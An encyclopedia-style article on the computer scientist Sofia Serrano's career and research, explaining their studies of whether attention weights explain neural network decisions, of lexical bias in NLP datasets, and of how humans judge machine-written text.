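# Sofia Serrano: career, research and public views on language models

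## Education, career and the ideas behind the research

Sofia Serrano is a computer scientist who works in natural language processing (NLP), the study and development of computer systems that handle human language. They received their PhD from the University of Washington in 2024 and are an assistant professor at Lafayette College, an undergraduate college in Easton, Pennsylvania. Most of their research concerns interpretability, or how well people can find out why a model produced a given output.

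Serrano's best-known paper is "Is Attention Interpretable?", which they wrote in 2019 with their doctoral adviser, Noah A. Smith. Many neural networks for language contain a component called attention, which assigns a numerical weight to each word of a text. Researchers had come to treat the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the network's decision. Serrano and Smith tested this assumption and found that the weights were an unreliable guide to those reasons.

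### From Carleton to Lafayette

Serrano studied at Carleton College in Minnesota from 2013 to 2017, earning a BA in computer science and mathematics. In a CV from mid-2025, Serrano also lists a semester in Budapest, a summer of research on combinatorics and algorithms at the University of Maryland, and a longer project with the Carleton computer scientist Anna Rafferty, from summer 2015 to spring 2017, that used Bayesian inference to diagnose students' misconceptions. This method starts with a probability for each mistaken idea that might explain a student's answers and revises those probabilities as more answers come in. Serrano's later work is somewhat similar because it also tries to find out what produced a set of answers, but with a neural network the researcher can also inspect and change the numbers inside the system.

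Serrano was a PhD student at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering from 2017 to 2024. The university says Smith designs algorithms that process language, music and other data to augment human capabilities, and also studies problems of research method such as evaluation. Smith co-directs OLMo, an effort to build open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, and is now the university's vice provost for artificial intelligence. Smith's interest in method is the most relevant to Serrano's work, since nearly all of Serrano's papers are about how to check claims that others in the field take for granted.

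Smith is a co-author of all six papers on Serrano's CV, four published and two still working papers. Several of the other co-authors came through the same group, Noah's ARK. Jesse Dodge, who worked on a 2023 study of biased training data, and Elizabeth Clark, the lead author of a 2021 study of how people judge machine-written text, both earned doctorates there. The political scientists Sarah Dreier and Emily Gade, who worked with Serrano on a study of government documents, each spent time in the group between 2018 and 2021. Zander Brumbaugh worked with Serrano and Smith on a 2023 guide to language models for general readers. Because the papers were written jointly, a reader usually cannot tell which ideas were Serrano's. The introduction to Serrano's dissertation and a short 2024 profile are better evidence of their own thinking.

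While at Washington, Serrano was a teaching assistant for the graduate NLP course in 2020 and for a combined graduate and undergraduate version in 2021, then taught the undergraduate course in winter 2023. They also mentored four undergraduate and master's students on research projects, and two of those students went on to PhD programmes elsewhere. In 2024 they were a finalist for the university's Excellence in Teaching Award.

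They joined Lafayette that fall, and Lafayette College's *2026-2027 Catalog* (2026) still lists them as an assistant professor of computer science. In their first year they taught Artificial Intelligence, Digital Media (twice) and Introduction to Computational Science. By summer 2025 they were supervising five undergraduates on three research projects. They had also run an independent study on NLP for Malagasy, the national language of Madagascar, and sat on thesis committees for students in physics and two branches of engineering. Labs at a college like this have no doctoral students or postdocs, so the professor does much of the research training.

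Serrano has raised that problem with colleagues elsewhere. In *How we teach undergraduates to do CS research*, at the computing education conference SIGCSE, Serrano, Bhagavatula and Hedayati (2026) invited other teachers to compare methods. They asked, among other things, how anyone can tell which methods work when a research mentor tries them on far fewer students than a class has.

Serrano's service to the field reflects the same interest. They have reviewed regularly for the main NLP conferences since 2021, including ten rounds of the reviewing system that several of them share. They reviewed for a workshop on teaching NLP in 2024 and helped run it in March 2026, when it met in Rabat, Morocco. With Aßenmacher, Biester and three others, Serrano edited the *Proceedings of the Seventh Workshop on Teaching Natural Language Processing (TeachNLP 2026)*, which contains seven long papers on teaching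 and ten short ones that present course materials. In their introduction, Aßenmacher and colleagues write that the field changes so fast that teachers must keep rebuilding their courses, and that it is difficult to balance technical detail against linguistics and knowledge of the subjects to which students will apply NLP.

Serrano also gives talks to people outside NLP. The Hanson Center (2025), which ran a series on AI and equity at Lafayette, hosted her March 2025 talk on how researchers can use language models they know to be biased. She gave a keynote at a Pennsylvania conference that summer.

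### Why explain models at all

In a 2024 Lafayette College profile of new faculty, Serrano described how their interests had changed. They came to NLP out of a fascination with human thought and how to model it in a form that computers can handle. Language seemed the way to do this because people express their thoughts through it. As the models got better, Serrano turned to explaining them to the people trying to understand them: "So my focus has undergone a bit of an inversion!" Serrano made the change because they strongly believed that NLP models must be understandable to do society the most good.

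Serrano mentioned ChatGPT as an example of the progress behind this change, but the change began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The attention paper, the earliest publication on Serrano's CV, appeared in 2019, within two years of the start of the PhD. The arrival of chatbots may therefore have strengthened an interest Serrano already had.

Serrano's dissertation, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (2024), makes a narrower and better-supported argument than the faculty profile's claim that understandable models are better for society. Serrano begins with a pattern in the field's recent history. Researchers introduce a new kind of model that scores better than the last one, and some time later other researchers find that it is biased, that its text degenerates, or that it fails on material only slightly different from its training data. Why do researchers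 keep finding these problems late?

Serrano argues that the field relies too heavily on test scores. To score a model, researchers run it on examples that they held back from training and count how often it is right. The score would be enough if the test covered everything they wanted from the model. Nobody can write such a test for a complicated task, because researchers leave some requirements unstated and the examples never cover everything that people will eventually type in. Knowing how the model works can fill part of that gap, because it lets researchers predict how the model will behave on inputs that they never tried. Serrano takes the core of this argument from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who argued in 2017 that interpretability makes up for incompleteness in the way people formalise a problem.

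A weakness of this argument is that an account of how a model works helps only if it is correct. A wrong account could be worse than none, since people would trust the model in exactly the situations that no test had covered. The dissertation is largely about this difficulty. Unlike an ordinary NLP task, a hypothesis such as "this model displays gender bias" usually has no answer key, so researchers must first define each term and then work out what result would convince them.

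Some researchers study whether users can follow an explanation and act on it. Serrano studies whether the explanation fits the model, which requires different experiments. A faithful explanation gives the model's true reasons, whether or not they look sensible to people. If a program rates a restaurant review as positive only because it contains the word "food", then an explanation that points to that word is faithful, although a false one that points to the reviewer's praise would please most readers. Asking people which explanation they prefer therefore cannot show which is faithful, a point Serrano takes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Even a wrong answer counts as interpretable on this definition if its explanation is faithful.

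Serrano's dissertation, submitted in September 2024, combines the attention study, the study of biased training data and a third project on a common way of choosing between explanation methods. Researchers test the methods on sentences where they already know which words a model must have used to get the answer, and see which method finds those words. Serrano examined whether the choice of test sentences can skew the result, for instance when the sentences are unlike the model's training text or when the known answer depends on grammar rather than meaning.

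### How a network turns words into a decision

Much of this research concerns text classifiers, programs that assign a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a restaurant review. Developers build a classifier from training data, a large collection of texts, each labeled with the answer the program should give. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns instead to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, so the next word serves as the label.

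A neural network contains a great many adjustable numbers, and training changes them so that the outputs match the labels more often. Training relies on the gradient, which measures how fast a result would change if one of these numbers changed slightly and the others stayed the same. During training, that result is the size of the error, and the training program moves every number a little in the direction that shrinks it. Researchers can also compute gradients on a finished network to see which of its parts a particular decision is most sensitive to. Training does not distinguish good reasons from coincidences. If reviewers who mention parking happen to be unhappy in the training data, the word "parking" will help reduce the error, and the classifier may come to rely on it.

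A network represents each word as a list of numbers. In many classifiers, an encoder then revises each list based on the surrounding words, so "bad" is represented differently in "not bad" than in "bad service". After this step, the list at each word's position combines information about the word and its context.

The classifier still has one list per word, so the number of lists varies with the length of the text, but the last stage of the network needs an input of fixed size. Attention solves this by taking a weighted average. According to Serrano's dissertation, every version of the mechanism computes a weight for each item, with no weight below zero and the weights summing to 1. It then multiplies each item's representation by its weight and adds up the results.

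A simplified example uses the three-word review "not bad food" and invented numbers. Each representation is a single number instead of a list of hundreds, and positive numbers push the decision towards "positive".

| Word | Attention weight | Representation | Weight × representation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| bad | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

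The weights sum to 1, and the weighted average is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.5. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.5), turns this into a probability of about 0.82 that the review is positive. The last column shows how fast that probability would rise if each attention weight increased slightly while the other two stayed fixed.

"Food" has half of the total attention weight but contributes only 0.1 of the 1.5, because its representation contains almost nothing for the weight to multiply. Someone who took the attention weights for an explanation would wrongly conclude that "food" mattered most. The gradient ranks "bad" first and "food" a distant last. "Bad" pushes towards "positive" here only because the encoder has mixed "not" into it, so even the correct statement that the decision depended on that position could mislead a reader who looked only at the word itself.

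Reading the weights is still appealing because they need no extra computation once the network has produced its answer, and because they come from inside the network, whereas many other explanation methods build a simplified copy of its behaviour from outside. Gradients also have a drawback, because they describe the effects of small changes, and reducing a weight from 0.5 to zero is not a small change. An invented example can show only that attention may not match influence, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in trained networks.

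## The test of whether attention weights explain decisions

People often highlight the words with high attention weights as a network's reasons for its output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) turned this habit into a testable claim that items with higher attention weights matter more to the output than items with lower ones. This claim treats the weights as a ranking of importance, which could be wrong.

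Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the mixed representations an encoder produces. They called this "the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet". Because encoders mix words together, the weights could meet this standard and still reveal little about the original text. Failing this test is therefore stronger evidence against attention as an explanation than failing a stricter one would be.

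### Erasing a weight

They used an erasure test, which removes part of what a model uses and measures how much the output changes. They ran the network's final layer twice on each text, first with the original attention weights and then with one or more of them set to zero. In the second run, they divided the remaining weights by their sum so that the total was again 1. The encoder's output was identical in both runs, so any difference in the model's output came from the erasure.

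Suppose a review has three sentences with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Setting the first weight to zero leaves a total of 0.4, and dividing the remaining weights by 0.4 gives new weights of 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because erasing one without rescaling shrinks the weighted average. The final layer never received such shrunken averages in training, so its response to them might be unrepresentative. Suppose the representation of every sentence is the number 2, so that all three carry the same evidence and losing one should make no difference. With rescaling, the average stays at 2 after the erasure. Without it, the average would fall to 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, and the probability given by the formula used earlier for "not bad food" would fall from 0.88 to 0.69 solely because of the missing weight.

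They compared the two outputs in two ways. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two full sets of class probabilities are. If p is the original set, q the set after erasure and m the average of the two, then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where KL(p‖m) is the sum over all classes of p × ln(p/m). The result is 0 when nothing has changed and can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The other measure is the decision flip, a change in the class that the model ranks first. It is cruder, but people usually offer attention weights as an explanation of the decision itself.

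The two measures can disagree. In "not bad food", erasing "food" would shift its half of the attention weight to the other two words and raise the probability of a positive review from 0.82 to 0.94. The divergence would show an effect, even though "food" had contributed almost nothing and the decision would still be positive.

### Twenty-four classifiers

Serrano and Smith trained classifiers on four datasets. For Yahoo Answers, the classifiers sorted questions into ten topics. For the other three, they predicted the rating that went with a review, with ten possible ratings for IMDB and five for Amazon and Yelp. The average text was 73 words long for Amazon and 395 for IMDB.

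Half of the classifiers were hierarchical. They used attention over words to represent each sentence, then attention over sentences to represent the whole text. The rest had a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so they erased sentences in the hierarchical classifiers and words in the others.

They also varied how much context the encoder could add to each item. The recurrent encoder passed information along the whole sequence in both directions, the convolutional encoder combined each item with at most two neighbours on either side, and some classifiers had no encoder. Two attention designs, three encoder settings and four datasets made 24 models. The models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 76%, which does not matter in a test of faithfulness.

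### Removing one item

The simplest experiment compared the item with the highest weight to another item chosen at random from the same text. For the hierarchical classifiers with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith reported these percentages of test texts:

| Dataset | Only removing the top item flips the decision | Only removing the random item does | Either removal does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
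| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The weights contain some information. When exactly one of the two removals flipped a decision, it was the removal of the top item 87% of the time on Yahoo and 74% on Amazon. Measured by divergence, removing the top item nearly always had the larger effect, and in most exceptions the two items had nearly equal weights.

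The last column fits less well with the idea that the top-weighted sentence is the reason for the decision. On Yahoo, neither removal changed the decision in 89.6% of cases, although these texts average only about six sentences. Even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two removals often affected the probabilities almost equally.

Suppose an item has attention weight a and representation h, and the weighted average of the whole text is A. Erasing the item and rescaling the other weights moves the average by a/(1 − a) × (A − h). A large weight magnifies the change, so attention is of some use as a predictor. But if the item resembles the rest of the text, A − h is close to zero and removing the item does almost nothing, whatever its weight. Serrano and Smith suspected this kind of redundancy. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any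 one of which would be enough to identify the topic.

Redundancy also limits what the single-item test can prove. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, while removing both may have a large effect. A top-weighted sentence could therefore look unimportant if another sentence in the text provided the same information, and only removing several items would reveal that it mattered.

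### Testing the whole ranking

Serrano and Smith therefore erased items in order of attention weight, from highest to lowest, until the decision flipped. If the weights rank importance well, the decision should flip after only a few erasures, and the erased items should be close to the smallest set that could flip it. Finding that smallest set means trying every combination, and a text with 20 items has more than a million.

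They avoided the search with an economical argument. To show that attention had not found the smallest set, they needed only some other ordering that flipped the decision with fewer removals. They tried three:

- a random order, as a minimum standard;
- the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, from highest to lowest;
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

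The gradient reflects what the representation contributes to the decision, which the attention weight leaves out. Multiplying the two takes both into account. Serrano and Smith did not treat either order as correct. They excluded texts with only one item and texts whose decision never changed, even after they replaced everything with a vector of zeros.

The attention order often produced a smaller decision-flipping set than the random order, but in models with encoders it did clearly worse than the gradient order. In 10 of those 16 models, the gradient order produced a smaller set than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order produced the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. The combined order usually did slightly better than the gradient order.

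In the appendix, however, when Serrano and Smith removed only the highest-ranked item, the gradient's choice flipped fewer decisions than attention's choice in 14 of the 24 models. The gradient's advantage must therefore come mostly from texts where several items have to be removed to flip the decision. Someone who wants to explain a decision by pointing to one sentence would not always do better with the gradient, though the combined order beat attention on this single-item test too, in every model.

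With every ordering, it also took a surprisingly large number of removals to change a model's decision. In some of the flat models with recurrent encoders, the decision on a typical text didn't change until nearly every word had been removed. Even a perfect ranking would be little help to a reader who had to consider hundreds of words at once.

### The effect of the encoder

The results changed when Serrano and Smith restricted the encoder. Decisions flipped after far fewer removals with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, at least in the flat models, and after fewer still with no encoder. In the models without encoders, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient did, or better.

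Their explanation is that a recurrent encoder spreads evidence across many words' representations. If a review contains the word "awful", the encoder can copy traces of it into the representations of dozens of other words. Erasing the representation at the position of "awful" then removes only one of the copies. A high weight on one word may also reflect its neighbours, as with "bad" in "not bad food". Without an encoder, a word's weight is roughly what people had taken it to be, a measure of that word's importance to the decision.

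This explanation fits the evidence well, but the models compared were trained separately and differ in other ways. Random orders also worked better in the models without an encoder, which suggests that their decisions were easier to overturn in general, so early flips alone would be weak evidence for the explanation. The improvement of attention relative to the gradient is stronger evidence, and a second research team found a similar pattern by another method.

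### The dispute over attention as explanation

That team was Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace of Northeastern University. The two studies were independent, although each pair thanked the other for discussions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace set a stricter standard than Serrano and Smith did by requiring attention to explain the decision in terms of the original words.

They first compared attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance, the gradient and the effect of deleting the word from the input. On IMDB reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient was about 0.37 with a recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with a simple encoder that processed each word separately. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

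Jain and Wallace then changed the weights themselves. Shuffling them at random often altered the output very little. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction, and frequently found them. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but the network classified the review as negative with equal confidence. They concluded that a highlighted word could not be *the* reason for an output if highlighting entirely different words could give the same output.

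Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the search for substitute weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

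They supported this argument with experiments. When they forced all the weights to be equal, performance barely fell on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one, with a maximum possible score of 1), so those datasets couldn't be used to test attention either way. They also trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights were less extreme than the hand-made ones and were less useful to a simpler classifier that saw each word without context. On IMDB, that classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the substitutes.

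Wiegreffe and Pinter mention Serrano and Smith's paper only in passing, and the objection about rival explanations mostly doesn't apply to it, because Serrano and Smith never looked for alternative weights that give the same answer. If one ranking needs ten removals to change a decision and another needs three, the first has put less important items near the top. This is true even if, as a defender of attention could argue, several sets of sentences might each support the decision and attention merely picked out one of them. Serrano and Smith were testing whether attention gives a faithful explanation, so the argument that it gives people a plausible one doesn't answer their criticism.

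Serrano and Smith did not report how well their classifiers would have done with equal weights instead of learned attention. This matters because where learned attention adds little, its weights are unlikely to explain much.

The complaint about overwriting trained weights also applies to Serrano and Smith's experiments. Rescaling keeps the total at 1, but an average that leaves out the 50 most heavily weighted words may still be unlike anything in training, and the vector of zeros at the end of the procedure is openly arbitrary. This casts some doubt on the finding that decisions flip late in the procedure. It affects the comparison between rankings less, because every ranking was tested with the same kind of erasure. Unnatural inputs could explain why the gradient ranking did better only if it were better at finding removals that confuse the final layer, rather than removals of real evidence.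 The experiments do not rule this out.

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) tested attention without erasure in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*. They built artificial inputs of nine segments, only one of which determined the correct class, so they knew where attention ought to go. One trained network classified every input correctly but gave the relevant segment the highest score only about 67% of the time. For one of the three classes, its attention favoured the irrelevant segments, and the part of the network that made the classification had learned to compensate. This is a toy example, but it shows that attention can be an unfaithful guide to a network's decisions even when the network is accurate and unaltered.

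Serrano and Smith acknowledged several limits to their tests. They studied only classification. In translation or text generation, almost any erasure might change the next word, so a flip would reveal little. They counted an item as important only if it supported the winning class. They tested only the final attention layer and one formula for computing the weights. They did not test multi-head self-attention, the type used in transformers, which are the networks behind today's language models.

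### Attention in transformers

A transformer has many layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that compute their own weights. The Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters, for example, has 28 layers of 24 heads, so it computes 672 attention weights from one word to another. Anyone who wants to highlight words by attention must first combine these weights into one number, usually by averaging them.

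Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that this average was a poor guide for some language models. They replaced it with a weighted combination of the heads' attention. For 2,000 training examples, they repeatedly deleted about half of the preceding text at random and recorded how the probability of the model's response changed. They then weighted each head according to how well its attention predicted those changes. On new texts, the weighted combination was about as accurate as running many erasures on each text, with a small fraction of the computation, and it beat a gradient method.

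The most important qualification of the 2019 result is that attention weights in transformers do contain the information needed to predict the effect of an erasure, but a reader cannot tell which heads to trust until someone has run the erasures. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a similar approach for a model that reasons about images.

Raw attention weights have continued to explain decisions poorly. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of a transformer trained on a problem in number theory, the input with the largest causal effect received almost no attention. One of the two inputs with the most attention was not among the ten most influential.

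Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention instead of erasing it. They raised the attention that four language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model and may have got worse in a larger Llama. In the fourth model, some improved and others got worse, for a net effect of about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter through what the network has stored at their positions, which is close to what Serrano and Smith proposed for recurrent encoders. However, the experiment is weaker than it looks, because they confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances but measured the lack of benefit over long ones.

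Few researchers now defend raw weights as a complete explanation, and much recent work combines them with other information. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), methods that combine attention with gradients generally do better than attention alone, as Serrano and Smith's combined order did in 2019. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists two techniques as standard for transformers. One multiplies attention through successive layers, and the other traces the output score back through the whole network, including the parts other than attention. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still describes the direct use of attention weights as debated. Kadem and Zheng would keep the weights as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

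The main open problem is therefore the quality of the intervention. Setting a head's output to zero can put a transformer into a state that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds further conditions based on experiments on GPT-2. The effect should be measured on a continuous scale, because a change in confidence may leave the predicted word the same, and the head should be compared with similar heads on data that wasn't used to choose it. Serrano and Smith already had a continuous measure and a random comparison, but their random item usually had a much smaller weight than the top one. Rescaling the remaining weights makes removing a heavily weighted item more disruptive almost automatically, so the single-item test probably overstated how well attention weights explain decisions.

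## Studies of biased data, human judges and political text

After the attention study, Serrano worked on the data used to train models and the human judgments used to score them, and also helped political scientists apply NLP to government records. Three published papers resulted, and Serrano led the one on training data.

### Words that give away the answer

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, studied lexical bias, a link between a word's presence and a label that the task itself does not justify. Such bias need not involve prejudice. Their main example is the word "nobody" in SNLI, a dataset with about 549,000 sentence pairs for training. For each pair, a classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The presence of "nobody" alone should not help the classifier decide, but in the training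 data, 2,368 of the pairs containing the word are labeled "contradiction" and only 13 have another label.

A program that answered "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appeared would be right on 99.5% of those pairs. It would also do well on the test data, which are skewed in the same way, so an ordinary accuracy score would not reveal the problem. Other researchers had often built special test sets without the bias in question, but Serrano and colleagues thought such sets would very likely contain other, unnoticed biases. They wanted a method that works on existing test data.

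Their solution was to divide the test items that contain a word into two groups, those whose correct label is the usual one for that word and those whose correct label is different. A model that hasn't learned to associate the word with its usual label should make mistakes at the same rate in both groups, while a model that relies on the word should do better on the first. A permutation test then measures how likely a difference at least that large would be by chance.

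Suppose ten test pairs contain "nobody", six with the usual label and four without it. A model gets seven right, including all six of the usual ones. The test keeps the number of correct answers at seven and considers every way of distributing them over the ten pairs. There are 120 ways, and in only four of them are all six usual pairs correct. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the errors fell at random, is therefore 4/120, or about 0.03. In general, with u usual items, n unusual items, c correct answers in total and k correct answers among the usual items,

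p = Σ C(u, i) × C(n, c − i) / C(u + n, c),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the sum runs over every possible i from k upwards.

Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly linked to each label, leaving out very common words such as "the". They pooled the test items containing these words into two groups, one where the item had the word's usual label and one where it had a different label. Testing about 150 words separately at the standard significance threshold of 0.05 would have produced seven or eight false alarms by chance. An item can belong to both groups if it contains two words with different usual labels.

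One weakness of the test is that unusual items may be harder or have wrong labels. In SNLI, the first sentence of each pair describes a photograph. Photographs rarely show what anyone's favourite thing is, so pairs containing "favorite" nearly always have the label "neutral". The few exceptions may be odd or careless examples, and a good model could fail on them without relying on the word. Serrano and colleagues raise this problem for the training data, but it affects the test data too.

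They first applied the test to RoBERTa-large, a transformer already trained on a large amount of general text. They trained it further on SNLI, QNLI and QQP. In QNLI the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP it decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. They found very strong evidence of bias on SNLI and QQP and weaker, mixed evidence on QNLI.

### Reweighting the training data

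The bias could have come from the general text that RoBERTa had seen earlier. To find out how much the datasets contributed, Serrano and colleagues reweighted them. Each training example received a weight that set how much it counted during training. They looked for weights that would give every label an equal share for every word:

(total weight of examples with the word and the label) / (total weight of examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels).

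SNLI has three labels, so "contradiction" should hold one third of the weight for "nobody" and the 13 other pairs should hold two thirds. If the weights within each group are equal, each of the 13 must count 2 × 2,368 / 13, or about 364, times as much as each of the 2,368 "contradiction" pairs, so a single careless label among the 13 would have a large influence.

Every example contains several words, so a weight that improves the balance for one word can worsen it for another. Serrano and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the best compromise across nearly every word that occurred at least 100 times, which meant thousands of words per dataset. They also checked 200 random pairs of adjacent words in each dataset they managed to balance. The table shows the average gap between a label's share of the examples containing a given word or word pair and its share of the whole dataset.

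| Dataset | Words used | Gap for words, before | After | Gap for word pairs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, had very little imbalance to begin with, and reweighting made it worse. Serrano and colleagues continued with the other three datasets.

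They trained new RoBERTa models on the reweighted data, and accuracy on held-out examples changed by only about a percentage point. They also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, from scratch, so that no bias could come from earlier text. The p-values below cover three training runs for each RoBERTa entry and one for each LSTM entry.

| Model and dataset | p-value, original data | p-value, reweighted data |
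|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.0057 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LSTM, SNLI | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| LSTM, QNLI | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| LSTM, QQP | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

The evidence of bias mostly became weaker but remained overwhelming, except for RoBERTa on QNLI. For the LSTM on QQP, it became even stronger.

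These numbers measure the strength of the evidence for bias, so a tiny p-value does not mean a large bias. If the example with ten test pairs had a hundred pairs and the same accuracy in each group, the p-value would fall from 0.03 to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, although the model would be no more biased. A higher p-value on the same test items suggests that the gap between the groups narrowed, but it doesn't show by how much.

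It is not very surprising that the models were still biased on SNLI, because its average imbalance fell by only about 30%, although many of the most skewed words improved far more. QQP is better evidence for the paper's conclusion, since its imbalance fell by more than two thirds and the models were still clearly biased. QNLI's imbalance fell by about the same proportion, and the RoBERTa models no longer showed clear bias there, though they had shown little before.

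Serrano and colleagues suggest several reasons why the bias persists. The rare examples may be of poor quality, as with "favorite". They also lack variety, since counting one sentence 364 times does not show the model any new way of using "nobody". Reweighting may also shift the bias to word pairs. When 13 sentences are given very large weights, any word pair in them that rarely occurs elsewhere becomes closely tied to their labels. A large network can learn many such pairs and may use them to recover the link between the single word and its label.

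The word-pair explanation fits SNLI, where the imbalance among pairs doubled. The imbalance hardly changed on QQP, so new imbalance can't be the main reason the QQP models stayed biased. But QQP's word pairs were already more skewed than those in the other two datasets, and the reweighting left that skew in place. Balancing the pairs as well and retraining the models would settle the question, but Serrano and colleagues did not do this.

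They conclude that researchers cannot treat bias in NLP purely as a "data problem" and may need to change the models instead.

Their experiments support the narrower claim that reweighting existing examples is often not enough. Collecting hundreds of new sentences that pair "nobody" with other labels would also change the data, and it would add variety that reweighting cannot. That might not work either, since Serrano and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nitish Joshi and He He in which adding edited examples to training data sometimes made other spurious correlations worse. Serrano and colleagues did not test any existing methods that change how a model learns, so the paper gives no evidence that those would do better. All the datasets were short English texts, and longer texts would be harder to balance because each contains more words.

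### Human judges of machine text

Generated text usually has no answer key, so researchers often pay people to rate it. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August et al., 2021) examined whether these ratings deserve to be the gold standard. Serrano was the third of six authors, and the work was named an outstanding paper at ACL 2021, a leading NLP conference.

The researchers recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read five passages, each a little over 100 words long. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes. Some were written by people and the rest by OpenAI's GPT-2 or its newer, much larger GPT-3. Participants rated each passage on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine and explained their answers.

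The judges identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it came from GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. The GPT-3 group called about two thirds of the passages human, although only half were. They were about as confident as the GPT-2 group, choosing a "definitely" rating around half the time.

Their explanations help show why. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 group, comments about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. Participants cited spelling mistakes as signs of both human and machine authorship. One participant thought a machine would not understand a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son, which came from a story GPT-3 had written.

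Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new participants. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors rather than rely on grammar or style. A second practised on three passages and saw the correct answers with explanations. The third compared three pairs of human and machine passages that began with the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-3.

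| Passages | No training | Instructions | Practice examples | Paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 48 | 50 | 57 | 56 |
| News | 51 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| Recipes | 50 | 50 | 56 | 51 |
| All | 50 | 52 | 55 | 53 |

Only the practice examples brought a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for any one type of passage. After seeing the examples, people doubled their share of comments about content to 50%. Content was a better thing to look at, but focusing on it was apparently not enough for them to judge 100-word passages correctly.

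The 2021 result is a poor guide to how well people can spot machine text today. It covers only two early models, and the planned pay of $10 an hour gave participants about seven and a half minutes for five passages. Models have since become far better writers, but many readers have become far more familiar with machine text.

The criticism of the rating method has remained more relevant. If raters judge mainly by grammar and style, a high score for "humanlike" text is weak evidence that the text is accurate or useful. Clark and colleagues recommended that researchers who use quick online ratings train the raters with examples, ask for their reasons and publish the instructions. They preferred tests in which people use the text for something, such as writing a story with a model's help.

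### Government archives and political speech

Early in the PhD, Serrano began working with political scientists on a study of religious language in the US Congress. Lin, then also a doctoral student of Smith's, lists it as a working draft by Dreier, Lin, Serrano, Gade and Smith on the partisan dimensions of religious rhetoric. The team combined close reading with NLP and presented the work in 2018 and 2019.

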